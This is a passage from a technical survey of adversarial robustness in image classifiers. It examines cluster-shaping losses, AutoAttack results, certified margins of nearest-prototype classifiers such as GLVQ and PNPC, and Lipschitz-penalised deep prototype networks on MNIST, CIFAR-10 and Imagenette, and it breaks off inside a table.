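Tighter clusters reduce s. With D = 10 and δ = 1.74, the condition requires L to be below 1.7 if s is 2. If the cluster collapses to a point, s is 0 and L can be as high as 2.9. The collapse raises the limit on L by two thirds, but a network in which a perturbation of size δ can move the representation 10 units has an L of at least 5.7.

Increasing D by rescaling the representations does not help, because L grows by the same factor. Spreading the class means more evenly helps, but in a collapsed network the angles between them are already equal and as wide as possible, and small perturbations still move images from one cluster to another.

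Alqithami (2026) proves in *CÆNL* that the geometry of clean representations cannot guarantee any particular degree of robustness. The proof uses four inputs in a unit square, two in each class, with horizontal coordinate u = 0.25 for the first class and u = 0.75 for the second. One network maps u to a representation coordinate that falls linearly from 0.98 at the first class to −0.98 at the second. The predicted class changes where this coordinate crosses zero, at u = 0.5, so every input can move by 0.25 before its prediction changes.

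A second network computes the same function except for two narrow spikes. Each spike starts at the inputs of one class and reverses the coordinate's sign a short distance η to their right. At the four inputs, both networks have identical representations, scatter, class scores and loss, but the second misclassifies all four when they are shifted right by η. With η = 0.001, the stretch ratio for that shift is almost 2,000, compared with about 4 in the first network. Since η can be as small as one likes, no measurement at the clean inputs can rule out an adversarial example arbitrarily close by.

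The proof shows what is possible but doesn't show what training usually produces. In practice, tighter clusters might still accompany smaller stretch ratios, and several groups have designed training losses in the hope that they do.

### Losses that reshape the clusters

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, an extended version of a 2019 conference paper, attribute adversarial examples to classes lying too close together in representation space. They give each class a learned prototype w_c and add a "prototype conformity loss" to cross-entropy. For an image of class y, it is

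‖φ(x) − w_y‖² − average over wrong classes j of (‖φ(x) − w_j‖² + ‖w_y − w_j‖²).

The first term pulls the representation towards its own prototype, while the others push it away from the wrong prototypes and push the prototypes apart. Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several layers, so that the classes separate well before the end of the network, and classify each input by its nearest prototype. They report 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100 under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.03.

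Their theoretical argument concerns the set of representations that an attacker can reach from a given image. Let λ be the greatest distance from the centre of this set to its edge. If the closest images of different classes are more than 2λ apart, the attacker cannot cross from one class to the other. The reasoning is sound, but λ depends on how much the network amplifies small input changes, and the loss does not measure λ when training uses only clean images.

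Scaling up the representations and prototypes can also lower the loss. If every representation is at its own prototype, the loss equals minus twice the average squared distance from that prototype to the others. Doubling all the representations and prototypes therefore makes the loss four times as negative without making an attack any harder.

In *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2021) fix the prototypes before training. For CIFAR-10, they first use an optimisation procedure to push ten points far apart in a 100-dimensional output space, then train the network on clean images only to draw each class towards its point. Their ResNet-18 classified 92.0% of clean test images correctly and 51.3% under 20 steps of PGD at the usual 8/255 limit. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 71.7% and 20.5%. The strongest adversarially trained network in their CIFAR-10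 comparison, a much larger one trained with TRADES, reached 56.6% under attack but only 84.9% on clean images.

These robustness results call for caution. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.3% to 48.4%, so the shorter search had missed some adversarial examples. When Serban and colleagues doubled the permitted change, the network kept more than 60% of its original accuracy under attack. They take this as a sign of resilience, but a search that gets stuck would also make accuracy fall slowly. Adversarial examples made for another network fooled theirs less often than direct attacks did, which rules out one common symptom of a misleading test, but not all of them.

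Another approach assigns each class its own block of coordinates. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) adds a penalty to the training loss on the squared values of all coordinates outside the block for the image's class. Ideally, the representations of different classes are then at right angles. The paper proves that a representation keeps its class if it moves by less than a certain margin. But the bound applies to changes in the representation, so without a limit on L it does not guarantee any distance that the image can move without changing class.

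The experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fit this interpretation. The penalty improved accuracy under random noise and a single-step gradient attack, but under 20 steps of PGD the network was about as accurate as one trained with cross-entropy alone. Random noise spreads its effect over many coordinates, so little of it falls in any one wrong block, whereas an iterative attack can concentrate its effect in one.

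### What stronger attacks found

When the gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction, PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist, so the measured accuracy is misleadingly high. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by combining four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, a third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

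The published accuracies of 46.7% for prototype conformity and 51.3% for repulsive prototypes were measured under PGD, so they are upper limits on accuracy under a stronger attack. Related methods have a poor record. An earlier defence by Tianyu Pang and colleagues classifies inputs by the nearest of several widely spaced centres. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that it proved ineffective in a 2020 study by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each defence.

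Alqithami used AutoAttack to test networks trained with a penalty on the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter. Alqithami's main aim was to improve accuracy when a network chooses which images people should label next. Alqithami trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, with six runs for each method. In the most accurate version, the penalty reduced the scatter ratio from about 4.0 to 1.6 and raised accuracy on clean images from 71.5% to 73.4%. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.010% without the penalty and 0.003% with it. Across all 12 methods tested, no run classified more than one of the 5,000 attacked images correctly.

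The clusters in this experiment were still loose, with more scatter within classes than between them. This limitation matters less because Su and colleagues studied collapsed networks with far tighter clusters, and those networks also failed on every attacked image. A second limitation is that every network failed almost completely, so the test could not detect a small improvement that might appear under a weaker attack.

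### Training on altered images

Adversarial training acts on the stretch ratio more directly. If a small change to a training image moves its representation towards another class, the loss rises, and training reduces that movement.

Su and colleagues trained networks in this way until the networks classified every clean and altered training image correctly. Both sets of images collapsed around the same class means, though the altered images remained somewhat more scattered. The angle between the clean and altered means first grew during training, as clusters formed and attacks began to carry images between them, and then fell towards zero. By the end, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was itself robust on the training images.

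The pattern did not hold on test images, where fewer than 40% of attacked images kept the correct label and their representations no longer formed evenly spaced clusters. Adversarially trained networks also showed less collapse on test images than ordinary networks did. The coinciding clusters on the training set therefore partly reflect how closely the network has fitted that set.

TRADES produces robust networks without collapse. Su and colleagues trained networks with it until both the cross-entropy on clean images and the penalty on changed outputs were close to zero. The representations were still about ten times as scattered, by their measure, as under adversarial training, and the class means did not become evenly spaced. The penalty compares each image with its own altered copy, so it can limit how much altering an image changes the output without drawing different images of the class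 together. It is unclear whether this explains the lack of collapse.

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, combine altered images with cluster shaping in a method called Adv-DPNP. Its prototypes also serve as the weight vectors of the classification layer, and they all have the same length. The training loss has four parts:

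- Cross-entropy applies to both clean and altered images.
- A squared-distance term pulls each representation, clean or altered, towards its class prototype.
- A repulsion term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival.
- A consistency term, similar to the one in TRADES, penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its altered copy.

Only clean images move the prototypes, so attacks during training cannot shift them. The table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Scatter is measured relative to the spacing between classes, so lower values mean tighter clusters. The attacked images in the scatter column come from PGD, and the last column gives the average angle between a class centre and the nearest other centre.

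| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Scatter, clean images | Scatter, attacked images | Angle to nearest rival (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.029 | 0.597 | 82 |
| Adversarial training | 83.8 | 48.2 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 74 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 49.0 | 0.156 | 0.254 | 80 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6 | 49.2 | 0.059 | 0.084 | 95 |

The ordinary network has the tightest clusters on clean images but classifies no attacked images correctly. Its scatter grows about twentyfold under attack, while scatter in the three robust networks at most doubles. The size of this increase, rather than the scatter on clean images, distinguishes the robust networks from the ordinary one.

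Among the three robust networks, cluster shape matters little for accuracy under attack. Compared with adversarial training, Adv-DPNP halves the scatter of attacked images and widens the average angle by 21 degrees, almost to the maximum for ten classes, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only one percentage point higher. TRADES has the loosest clusters of the three, yet its accuracy is within 0.2 points of Adv-DPNP's. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.4% for Adv-DPNP, 25.0% for adversarial training, and 25.7% for a variant that rescales representations and weight vectors to a fixed length.

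The benefit is clearer on clean images, where Adv-DPNP gained 0.9 percentage points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. Adv-DPNP differs from adversarial training in several ways, so cluster shaping may not explain all of the gain.

### Compactness as a cause of robustness

Compact clusters on clean images are neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Collapsed networks with ordinary training have them and still fail under attack, while networks trained with TRADES are robust without them. The clusters often appear in adversarially trained networks because training to zero error tends to produce collapse, whether the images are clean or altered.

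Compactness may still help modestly once something else keeps L small. Reducing s can satisfy the condition s + L · δ < D/2 only if L · δ is already less than half the distance between the class means. The small gains of Adv-DPNP over adversarial training are consistent with this. In an ordinary network, L · δ is larger than the whole distance between the class means, so the condition fails even if s is zero.

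## The guaranteed safe distance of a nearest-prototype classifier

A classifier can keep its Lipschitz constant small by comparing the input directly with prototypes in input space, without a network. Then φ(x) = x, every stretch ratio is exactly 1, and two distances are enough to calculate how far an input can safely move.

The classic nearest-prototype classifier is learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Khan and colleagues trace to a 1990 paper by Teuvo Kohonen. LVQ stores one or more prototypes per class and assigns each input the class of the closest prototype. The prototypes are learned vectors with as many numbers as an input, so a prototype for MNIST digits is a picture with 784 pixel values. In Kohonen's basic training rule, the closest prototype moves towards a training example of its own class and away from an example of any other class.

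Generalized LVQ (GLVQ), which Sato and Yamada introduced in 1995, replaces this rule with a loss. Let d⁺ be the distance from a training example to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The loss is

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻).

The loss is (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ is the example's distance to the nearest right-class prototype and d⁻ is its distance to the nearest wrong-class prototype. It lies between −1 and 1, and is negative exactly when the classifier is right. When d⁺ is 2 and d⁻ is 5, the loss is −3/7, or about −0.43. Each training step pulls the nearest right-class prototype towards the example and pushes the nearest wrong-class prototype away. The derivatives of the loss with respect to d⁺ and d⁻ are in the ratio d⁻ to −d⁺, so at these distances the pull is 2.5 times as strong as the push. The denominator keeps training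 stable, because without it, pushing the wrong-class prototype ever farther away would lower the loss without limit.

### A guarantee from the triangle inequality

Suppose someone changes a correctly classified input x by a distance δ. By the triangle inequality, the nearest right-class prototype is then at most d⁺ + δ away, and every wrong-class prototype is at least d⁻ − δ away. The class cannot change as long as d⁺ + δ < d⁻ − δ, which means

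δ < (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2.

The right-hand side is the hypothesis margin. If the nearest correct prototype is 2 away and the nearest wrong one is 5 away, the margin is 1.5. A change of length 1.4 then leaves that correct prototype at most 3.4 away and every wrong one at least 3.6 away.

The name "hypothesis margin" comes from a different question, which is how far the prototypes can move before the class of a fixed input changes. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) prove in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* that the same formula gives this distance. They connect the two questions by showing that moving the input changes the distances in the same way as moving all the prototypes together in the opposite direction. The hypothesis margin is calculated with each prototype free to move in its own worst direction, so it can never exceed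 the distance that the input can safely move.

The margin can also help to detect attacks. If an input has a margin above ε, nobody can have produced it by changing an image of a different predicted class by ε or less. A system that rejects every input with a margin of ε or less will therefore catch all such attacks, but it will also reject some genuine images. For a GLVQ classifier on MNIST with ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance, Saralajew and colleagues report a rejection rate of about 20% on the test set. Most of the rejected nines were close to a prototype of the digit four.

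### The exact distance to the boundary

The hypothesis margin is safe but often shorter than necessary. In ℓ2 distance, the points equally far from two prototypes w⁺ and w⁻ form a flat boundary halfway between them. If the prototypes are a distance D apart, the distance from x to this boundary is

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2D).

This equals the hypothesis margin multiplied by (d⁺ + d⁻) / D. The factor is at least 1, because D cannot exceed d⁺ + d⁻.

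In the earlier example, x is at distances 2 and 5 from the two prototypes. If x lies on the line between them, the prototypes are 7 apart and the exact distance is 21/14, or 1.5. If x lies on the same line but beyond the nearer prototype, they are 3 apart and the exact distance is 21/6, or 3.5. The hypothesis margin is 1.5 in both cases because it depends only on the two distances from x, and 1.5 is the smallest exact distance they allow.

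With several prototypes per class, an input that crosses this boundary may still be closest to another prototype of its own class. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, therefore find, for each wrong-class prototype, the smallest change that brings the input at least as close to that prototype as to every right-class one. The safe distance is the size of the smallest of these changes. For ℓ2 distance, each search is a convex optimisation problem that standard methods can solve. Voráček and Hein also require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some changes and so can lengthen the safe distance but not shorten it.

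In an MNIST classifier with 400 prototypes per class, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.39, while the exact safe distance averaged 1.99. Boundary distances between pairs of prototypes gave a lower bound on the safe distance that averaged 1.86, or 1.96 when the calculation included the limits on pixel values. The exact calculation took about half a second per digit.

### Other measures of distance

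The argument for the hypothesis margin works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Saralajew and colleagues prove it for every seminorm, a measure of length that can be zero for some nonzero changes. For example, some versions of LVQ learn a matrix Q and use ‖Q(x − w)‖ as the distance, so that features useful for classification count for more. If Q gives a feature zero weight, the certificate covers changes of any size to that feature. But a change that is small in ℓ2 distance may be large after multiplication by Q, so such a classifier can appear fragile in standard tests.

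Another variant, generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ), replaces each prototype with a flat set of points, formed by adding every linear combination of a few learned directions to a central vector. These directions can capture common variations such as the slant of a digit. The distance from x to the set is the distance to its nearest point, and the hypothesis margin is still a valid certificate.

Converting a guarantee from one distance to another can weaken it. An ℓ2 margin of r guarantees the same class only for ℓ∞ changes below r/√n, where n is the number of input values. For MNIST, √n is 28, so an ℓ2 margin of 1.58 guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.056. Voráček and Hein avoid this loss by calculating the ℓ∞ distance to the ℓ2 boundary directly. They replace D in the boundary formula with the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes' coordinates. Their classifier had a certified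 accuracy of 85.8% on MNIST for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1.

### Results on digits and photographs

Voráček and Hein call their classifier PNPC. Its training maximises a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, up to a cap that keeps a few very safe examples from outweighing the rest. The table compares PNPC with the classifiers of Saralajew and colleagues. The last two columns give certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes up to the stated length.

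| Data and length of change | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Certified by hypothesis margin (%) | Certified by exact distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | GLVQ | 95.8 | 34.4 | 67.1 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GTLVQ | 97.1 | 44.7 | – |
| MNIST, 1.58 | PNPC | 97.3 | – | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GLVQ | 48.6 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GTLVQ | 59.5 | 44.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | PNPC | 49.2 | – | 41.9 |

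On MNIST, the exact calculation nearly doubles the certified accuracy of the same GLVQ classifier, so the hypothesis margin failed to certify about half of its robust predictions. PNPC also outperformed the compared neural networks with deterministic guarantees, the best of which reached 62.8%. At radius 1.5, randomised smoothing reached 81.8% and PNPC 75.5%, but that version of smoothing could not certify any predictions at radius 2, where PNPC reached 56.1%.

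Prototypes in pixel space are much weaker on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt, the large Lipschitz network described earlier, reached 73.2% certified accuracy at the same radius when trained without generated images. The prototypes' main problem is low ordinary accuracy rather than fragility, since GLVQ's score is only seven percentage points lower in the exact column than in the accuracy column.

The hypothesis margin is faster to compute because it needs one pass through the classifier and almost no extra arithmetic, while the smoothing method in Saralajew and colleagues' comparison needs about 100,000 passes per image. They report that smoothing took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, enough time for GLVQ to certify the whole test set.

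Comparing inputs with prototypes is not enough alone to make a classifier robust. Saralajew and colleagues also tested robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ), which converts squared distances into probabilities with softmax and trains with cross-entropy. Its accuracy on MNIST was 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for a GLVQ classifier trained with ℓ∞ distance. But under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.3, RSLVQ got every image wrong, while GLVQ got 83.6% right and had a certified accuracy of 79.4%.

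The loss probably explains the difference. Cross-entropy falls as the difference between squared distances grows, and prototypes far from the data can make that difference large even when the margin is small. At distances 100 and 101, the squares differ by 201, so RSLVQ gives the nearer class a probability of almost 1, but the hypothesis margin is only 0.5. The GLVQ loss at these distances is −1/201, close to its value of zero at the boundary, so training can still lower the loss by increasing the margin.

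### A certificate in perceptual distance

Pixel distance works badly for photographs, so Voráček and Hein also built a classifier on LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS passes each image x through a fixed network, here AlexNet. It rescales the outputs of several layers to a standard length at each position and joins them into one representation φ(x). In the version they used, the LPIPS distance between two images is the ℓ2 distance between their representations. The prototypes are learned vectors in this representation space.

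The certificate guarantees that no image within a given LPIPS distance of x gets a different class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had an accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Its accuracy was 70.3% under an attack designed for LPIPS, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. The gap exists partly because the certificate has to cover many points in representation space that no image maps to. Voráček and Hein narrow the gap by using the fact that the representations have no negative coordinates and have a fixed length at each position. An adversarially trained 50-layer network from earlier work had an accuracy of 71.6%, which fell to 9.8% under attack.

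The guarantee does not limit how far a small pixel change moves φ(x), which depends on AlexNet. When Voráček and Hein attacked the pixels, accuracy fell to 49% with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The last attack succeeded even on the images with a certificate, so it must have moved each of them beyond its certified LPIPS distance. A change of 8/255 is barely visible, so the LPIPS distance can be large between two images that look almost the same to a person. The certificate is sound, but its value as a guarantee about visual similarity depends on how well a fixed network imitates human judgement.

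### Networks that add up evidence from many prototypes

Some classifiers combine evidence from all their prototypes instead of choosing the nearest one. Like the class scores in DUQ, a radial basis function turns the distance to prototype w_k into a similarity between 0 and 1,

exp(−‖x − w_k‖ / σ_k),

where the width σ_k sets how quickly the similarity falls. Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, prove a safe distance for such networks.

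The idea is easiest to see when all the weights are positive. If the input moves by δ, each distance changes by at most δ, so each similarity, and hence each class score, changes by at most a factor of exp(δ/σ), where σ is the smallest width. The predicted class stays ahead as long as

δ < (σ/2) · ln(highest score / second-highest score).

With one prototype per class, equal weights and equal widths, the bound is the hypothesis margin, so distances of 2 and 5 again give 1.5. The full network also uses the absence of a pattern as evidence, which makes the formula longer but keeps the same basic form. If a deep network computes a representation first, the bound gives a safe distance only for changes in the representation.

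The MNIST results below are for ℓ2 changes of up to 1. GLVQ had two prototypes per class, and each of the two networks had 20 prototypes that the classes could share.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| Network, ordinary loss | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| Network, robustness loss | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |

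The robustness loss trains the network to increase the bound. It raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under attack by about five percentage points. A classifier with higher certified accuracy can therefore be easier to prove robust without being more resistant to attacks. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues attribute the looser bound to repeated use of the triangle inequality, which assumes the worst case each time.

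### Whether inputs near their prototype are safer

Being close to a prototype of the right class does not make an input safe if a rival prototype is also close. An input at distance 1 from its own prototype and 2 from the nearest rival has a hypothesis margin of 0.5. An input at distances 4 and 10 has a margin of 3, although it is four times as far from its own prototype.

If the distances between prototypes are known, an input's closeness to its own prototype does guarantee a minimum margin. If D now denotes the distance from that prototype to the nearest wrong-class prototype, the hypothesis margin is at least D/2 − d⁺. An input exactly on its prototype has a margin of D/2, and Saralajew and colleagues prove that this is also its exact safe distance.

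Moving an input straight towards its own prototype never reduces the hypothesis margin, because d⁻ cannot shrink faster than d⁺, but it can reduce the exact safe distance. In the earlier example with the input beyond the right prototype, the exact distance was 3.5. Moving the input onto the prototype reduces it to 1.5, because the prototype is closer to the boundary. The inputs of a class with the largest safe distance can therefore be unusual ones on the side away from other classes.

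In trained deep networks, typical examples do tend to be harder to attack. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, scored images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in five ways. One score was adversarial distance, the length of the smallest change an attack found that altered the predicted class. The others asked:

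- how little the prediction changed when the network trained further on data without the image;
- how well several different networks agreed on the image;
- how confident those networks were;
- whether networks still classified the image reliably when privacy protections kept them from memorising individual examples.

The five scores were strongly correlated overall. Adversarial distance correlated especially strongly with stability under further training on the three smaller datasets, and most strongly with agreement and confidence on ImageNet.

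People's judgements also partly matched the scores. Carlini and colleagues showed 400 people sets of nine images from one class and asked them to pick either the most or the least representative image. When people picked the worst MNIST digit, 25% of their choices were in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with the 10% expected by chance. In a side study where 50 people saw the same sets, agreement was 80% on the worst image and 27% on the best.

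This is indirect evidence about prototypes, because none of the five scores measures distance to a class mean or any other prototype. The correlation also has clear exceptions. Handwritten 1s in MNIST get very high confidence, but a small change is enough to turn them into another class. They are typical of their class and still close to a rival, a combination that the formula allows for.

Carlini and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 images from either the typical or the atypical end of the adversarial-distance ranking. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on typical images withstood larger changes to their inputs than those trained on atypical images, but were only about as robust as a network trained on the full dataset.

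## Extending the guarantee through a deep network

Prototypes in pixel space have a provable safe distance, but they classify photographs poorly. GLVQ classified only 48.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from their pixels. Khan and colleagues put a GLVQ classifier on top of a small deep network and reached 79.2%. The hypothesis margin is then computed from distances between representations, so a guarantee about images also needs a limit on how much the network can amplify a change in the input.

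### Why the margin alone is not enough

Suppose a network has one input number and one output number, and its two prototypes have representations 0 and 10. An input with representation 3.5 is 3.5 from one prototype and 6.5 from the other, so its hypothesis margin is 1.5. If the network's slope is 3 near this input, the input must move by 0.5 to reach the class boundary at 5. If the slope is 3,000, a move of 0.0005 is enough. The representation, the distances and the margin are the same in both cases.

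The perceptual classifier of Voráček and Hein has this weakness in practice, since barely visible pixel changes overturned every certified prediction.

### The composition theorem

Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove how a guarantee about representations carries over to inputs. Suppose that two conditions hold for an input x:

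- The classifier gives the same class to every representation within ε of φ(x).
- For every input y near x, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

Then the whole system gives x and y the same class whenever ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε/L. To prove this, take any such y. Its representation satisfies

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ ≤ L · (ε/L) = ε,

so by the first condition its class is the same.

For a nearest-prototype classifier, the hypothesis margin can serve as ε. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 3, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the predicted class.

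The second condition only has to hold within the claimed radius of x. If L = 3 is known to hold only within 0.2 of x, the guaranteed radius can be at most 0.2, because the network may stretch distances by more than a factor of 3 beyond that.

Setting ε to the exact distance to the boundary instead of the hypothesis margin gives a larger input radius. In the earlier example, with distances of 2 and 5 to two prototypes that are 3 apart, the hypothesis margin is 1.5 and the exact distance is 3.5. With L = 3, the input radius grows from 0.5 to about 1.17.

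Khalid and Paaßen call their theorem "somewhat trivial", and the idea is older. Luo and colleagues review a general version for class scores, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) had already certified a classifier based on class means by dividing a distance between representations by L. The theorem is still useful because it separates the margin around φ(x) from the proved limit on how much φ stretches distances around x, and a deep prototype classifier needs both.

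### Why a small L gains nothing by itself

Dividing every representation by 100 reduces L from 3 to 0.03 and the margin from 1.5 to 0.015. The radius is still 0.5 because it depends only on the ratio of the margin to L.

This ratio has a ceiling that no choice of L can raise. Suppose L holds for all inputs and each prototype is the representation of an image. If v is the image behind any wrong-class prototype, then

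margin ≤ ½ · ‖φ(x) − φ(v)‖ ≤ ½ · L · ‖x − v‖.

The radius that the theorem gives is therefore at most half the pixel distance from x to v.

Training can also easily satisfy a limit on L by rescaling. If the network shrinks its representations and the classification layer enlarges its weights by the same factor, every prediction and every adversarial example stays the same. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller L also shrinks the margin. To improve robustness, training has to reduce the stretch towards other classes more than it reduces the spacing between classes.

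### Training with noisy neighbours

Khan and colleagues extend the conference paper by Khalid and Paaßen with more attacks and a closer look at the training method, which has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a neighbour y. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other datasets, and each training batch uses fresh noise.
2. Compute the penalty max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² · ‖x − y‖²), which is zero if the stretch ratio for the pair is at most L.
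3. Add the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the cross-entropy loss, and train the network together with an ordinary linear classification layer.
4. Freeze the network. Start one prototype per class from a randomly chosen training image, then adjust its pixels to lower the GLVQ loss.

The last step keeps every prototype an image, so its representation is one that the network can actually produce.

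The main experiments use L = 0.032 and λ = 10. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an image by about 2.8, so its representation can move by about 0.09 without penalty. If the representation moves by 0.3 instead, the penalty before weighting is 0.3² − 0.09², or about 0.082.

Khan and colleagues chose L after trying values from 0 to 1. At 0.707 and above, the penalty was almost zero because ordinary training already kept nearly all sampled stretch ratios below the limit. At 0.032, training went almost exactly as it did at L = 0, which penalises any movement of the representation. Only a network that ignores its input could satisfy L = 0 completely, but such a network could not separate the classes, which is necessary to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

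The method takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs only one extra pass through the network per batch, rather than a search for the worst change to each image. Some of that saving is lost if training converges more slowly. On Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the penalised network reached 65.1% validation accuracy after 50 passes through the data, compared with 74.7% without the penalty.

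### How the trained classifiers performed

Khan and colleagues tested three classification heads, the final rules that turn a representation into a class. The heads were the linear layer from step 3, GLVQ and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin. They used each head with and without the penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, training every model five times and testing it each time on a different fifth of the images.

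The penalty made little difference to ordinary accuracy on MNIST but reduced it on the photographs:

| Head | Penalty | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| Linear | Yes | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| SVM | No | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| SVM | Yes | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| GLVQ | No | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| GLVQ | Yes | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

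For GLVQ, the penalty cost 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on Imagenette.

The experiments used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change and searches for the smallest one, measured in ℓ2 distance, that alters the predicted class.

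The benefit was clearest on MNIST. With changes of up to 0.20 per pixel, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM and about 53% under PGD, where every model without the penalty was close to zero. The penalty also nearly doubled the average C&W change needed to fool the network with all three heads, from 1.57 to 2.93 for GLVQ and from 0.91 to 1.79 for each of the other two.

However, MNIST doesn't require a deep network. The pixel-space GLVQ classifier based on ℓ∞ distance had a certified accuracy of 79.4% at the larger limit of 0.3 and an ordinary accuracy of 96.3%. The deep version's ordinary accuracy is about two percentage points higher, but it lacks the guarantee.

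On CIFAR-10, the average C&W change for GLVQ was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, it was 0.387 without the penalty and 0.414 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Two runs of the same attack on Imagenette gave 0.36 and 0.46 for the unpenalised linear head.

The results under PGD and FGSM were more favourable. GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust model on CIFAR-10 under both attacks. On Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty did best under PGD as long as accuracy remained substantial. GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust under FGSM once the limit exceeded about 0.016, but its accuracy was only 10.8% at the largest limit, 0.067.

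The paper contradicts itself about whether the penalty helped the linear and SVM heads on CIFAR-10. Its results section reports that the penalty clearly helped both heads against small changes, though less as the changes grew, but its discussion section says the penalty helped these heads only on MNIST.

### Whether the prototype head explains the difference

Khan and colleagues consider the choice of head more important than the penalty. Even without the penalty, GLVQ was more robust than the linear and SVM heads under FGSM on all three datasets. They attribute this to the hypothesis margin and write that a linear layer with softmax has no margin of its own.

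That explanation is incomplete because, with one prototype per class, choosing the nearest prototype is itself a linear rule, so all three heads have flat boundaries in representation space. For a linear layer, the distance from φ(x) to the boundary between classes i and j is the gap between their scores divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖. This distance can serve as ε in the composition theorem just as well as GLVQ's margin can. GLVQ may still place its boundaries better.

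The attacks may also account for part of the difference. FGSM and PGD used the GLVQ loss against GLVQ and cross-entropy against the other heads, and one loss may produce stronger attacks than the other. PGD also started from only one random point per image. Khan and colleagues name AutoAttack as a stronger test for future work. They report that it found lower accuracy than originally claimed for all but one of 49 earlier defences, with a drop of more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

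They also warn other researchers about a mistake they made in preliminary experiments with L = 1, where they included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase. The penalty works against adversarial changes, so the attack became weaker and the model looked much more robust than it was. In the later experiments, the attack used only the classification loss.

The conference paper also used L = 1, and tested only FGSM. It reported that GLVQ with the penalty consistently outperformed the other models on all three datasets. Khan and colleagues do not say whether the preliminary experiments that contained the mistake were the ones in the conference paper.

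### Why the radius is not certified

It would be wrong to divide a margin by 0.032 and call the result a certified radius, because 0.032 is the target for L and not a proved limit. At the chosen weight of λ = 10, about 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded it. A heavier penalty brings more pairs within the limit, but on photographs it costs a great deal of accuracy:

| Dataset | Penalty weight λ | Pairs over the limit (%) | Average stretch ratio | Accuracy (%) |
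|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 86.7 | 0.049 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 10 | 25.2 | 0.028 | 98.3 |
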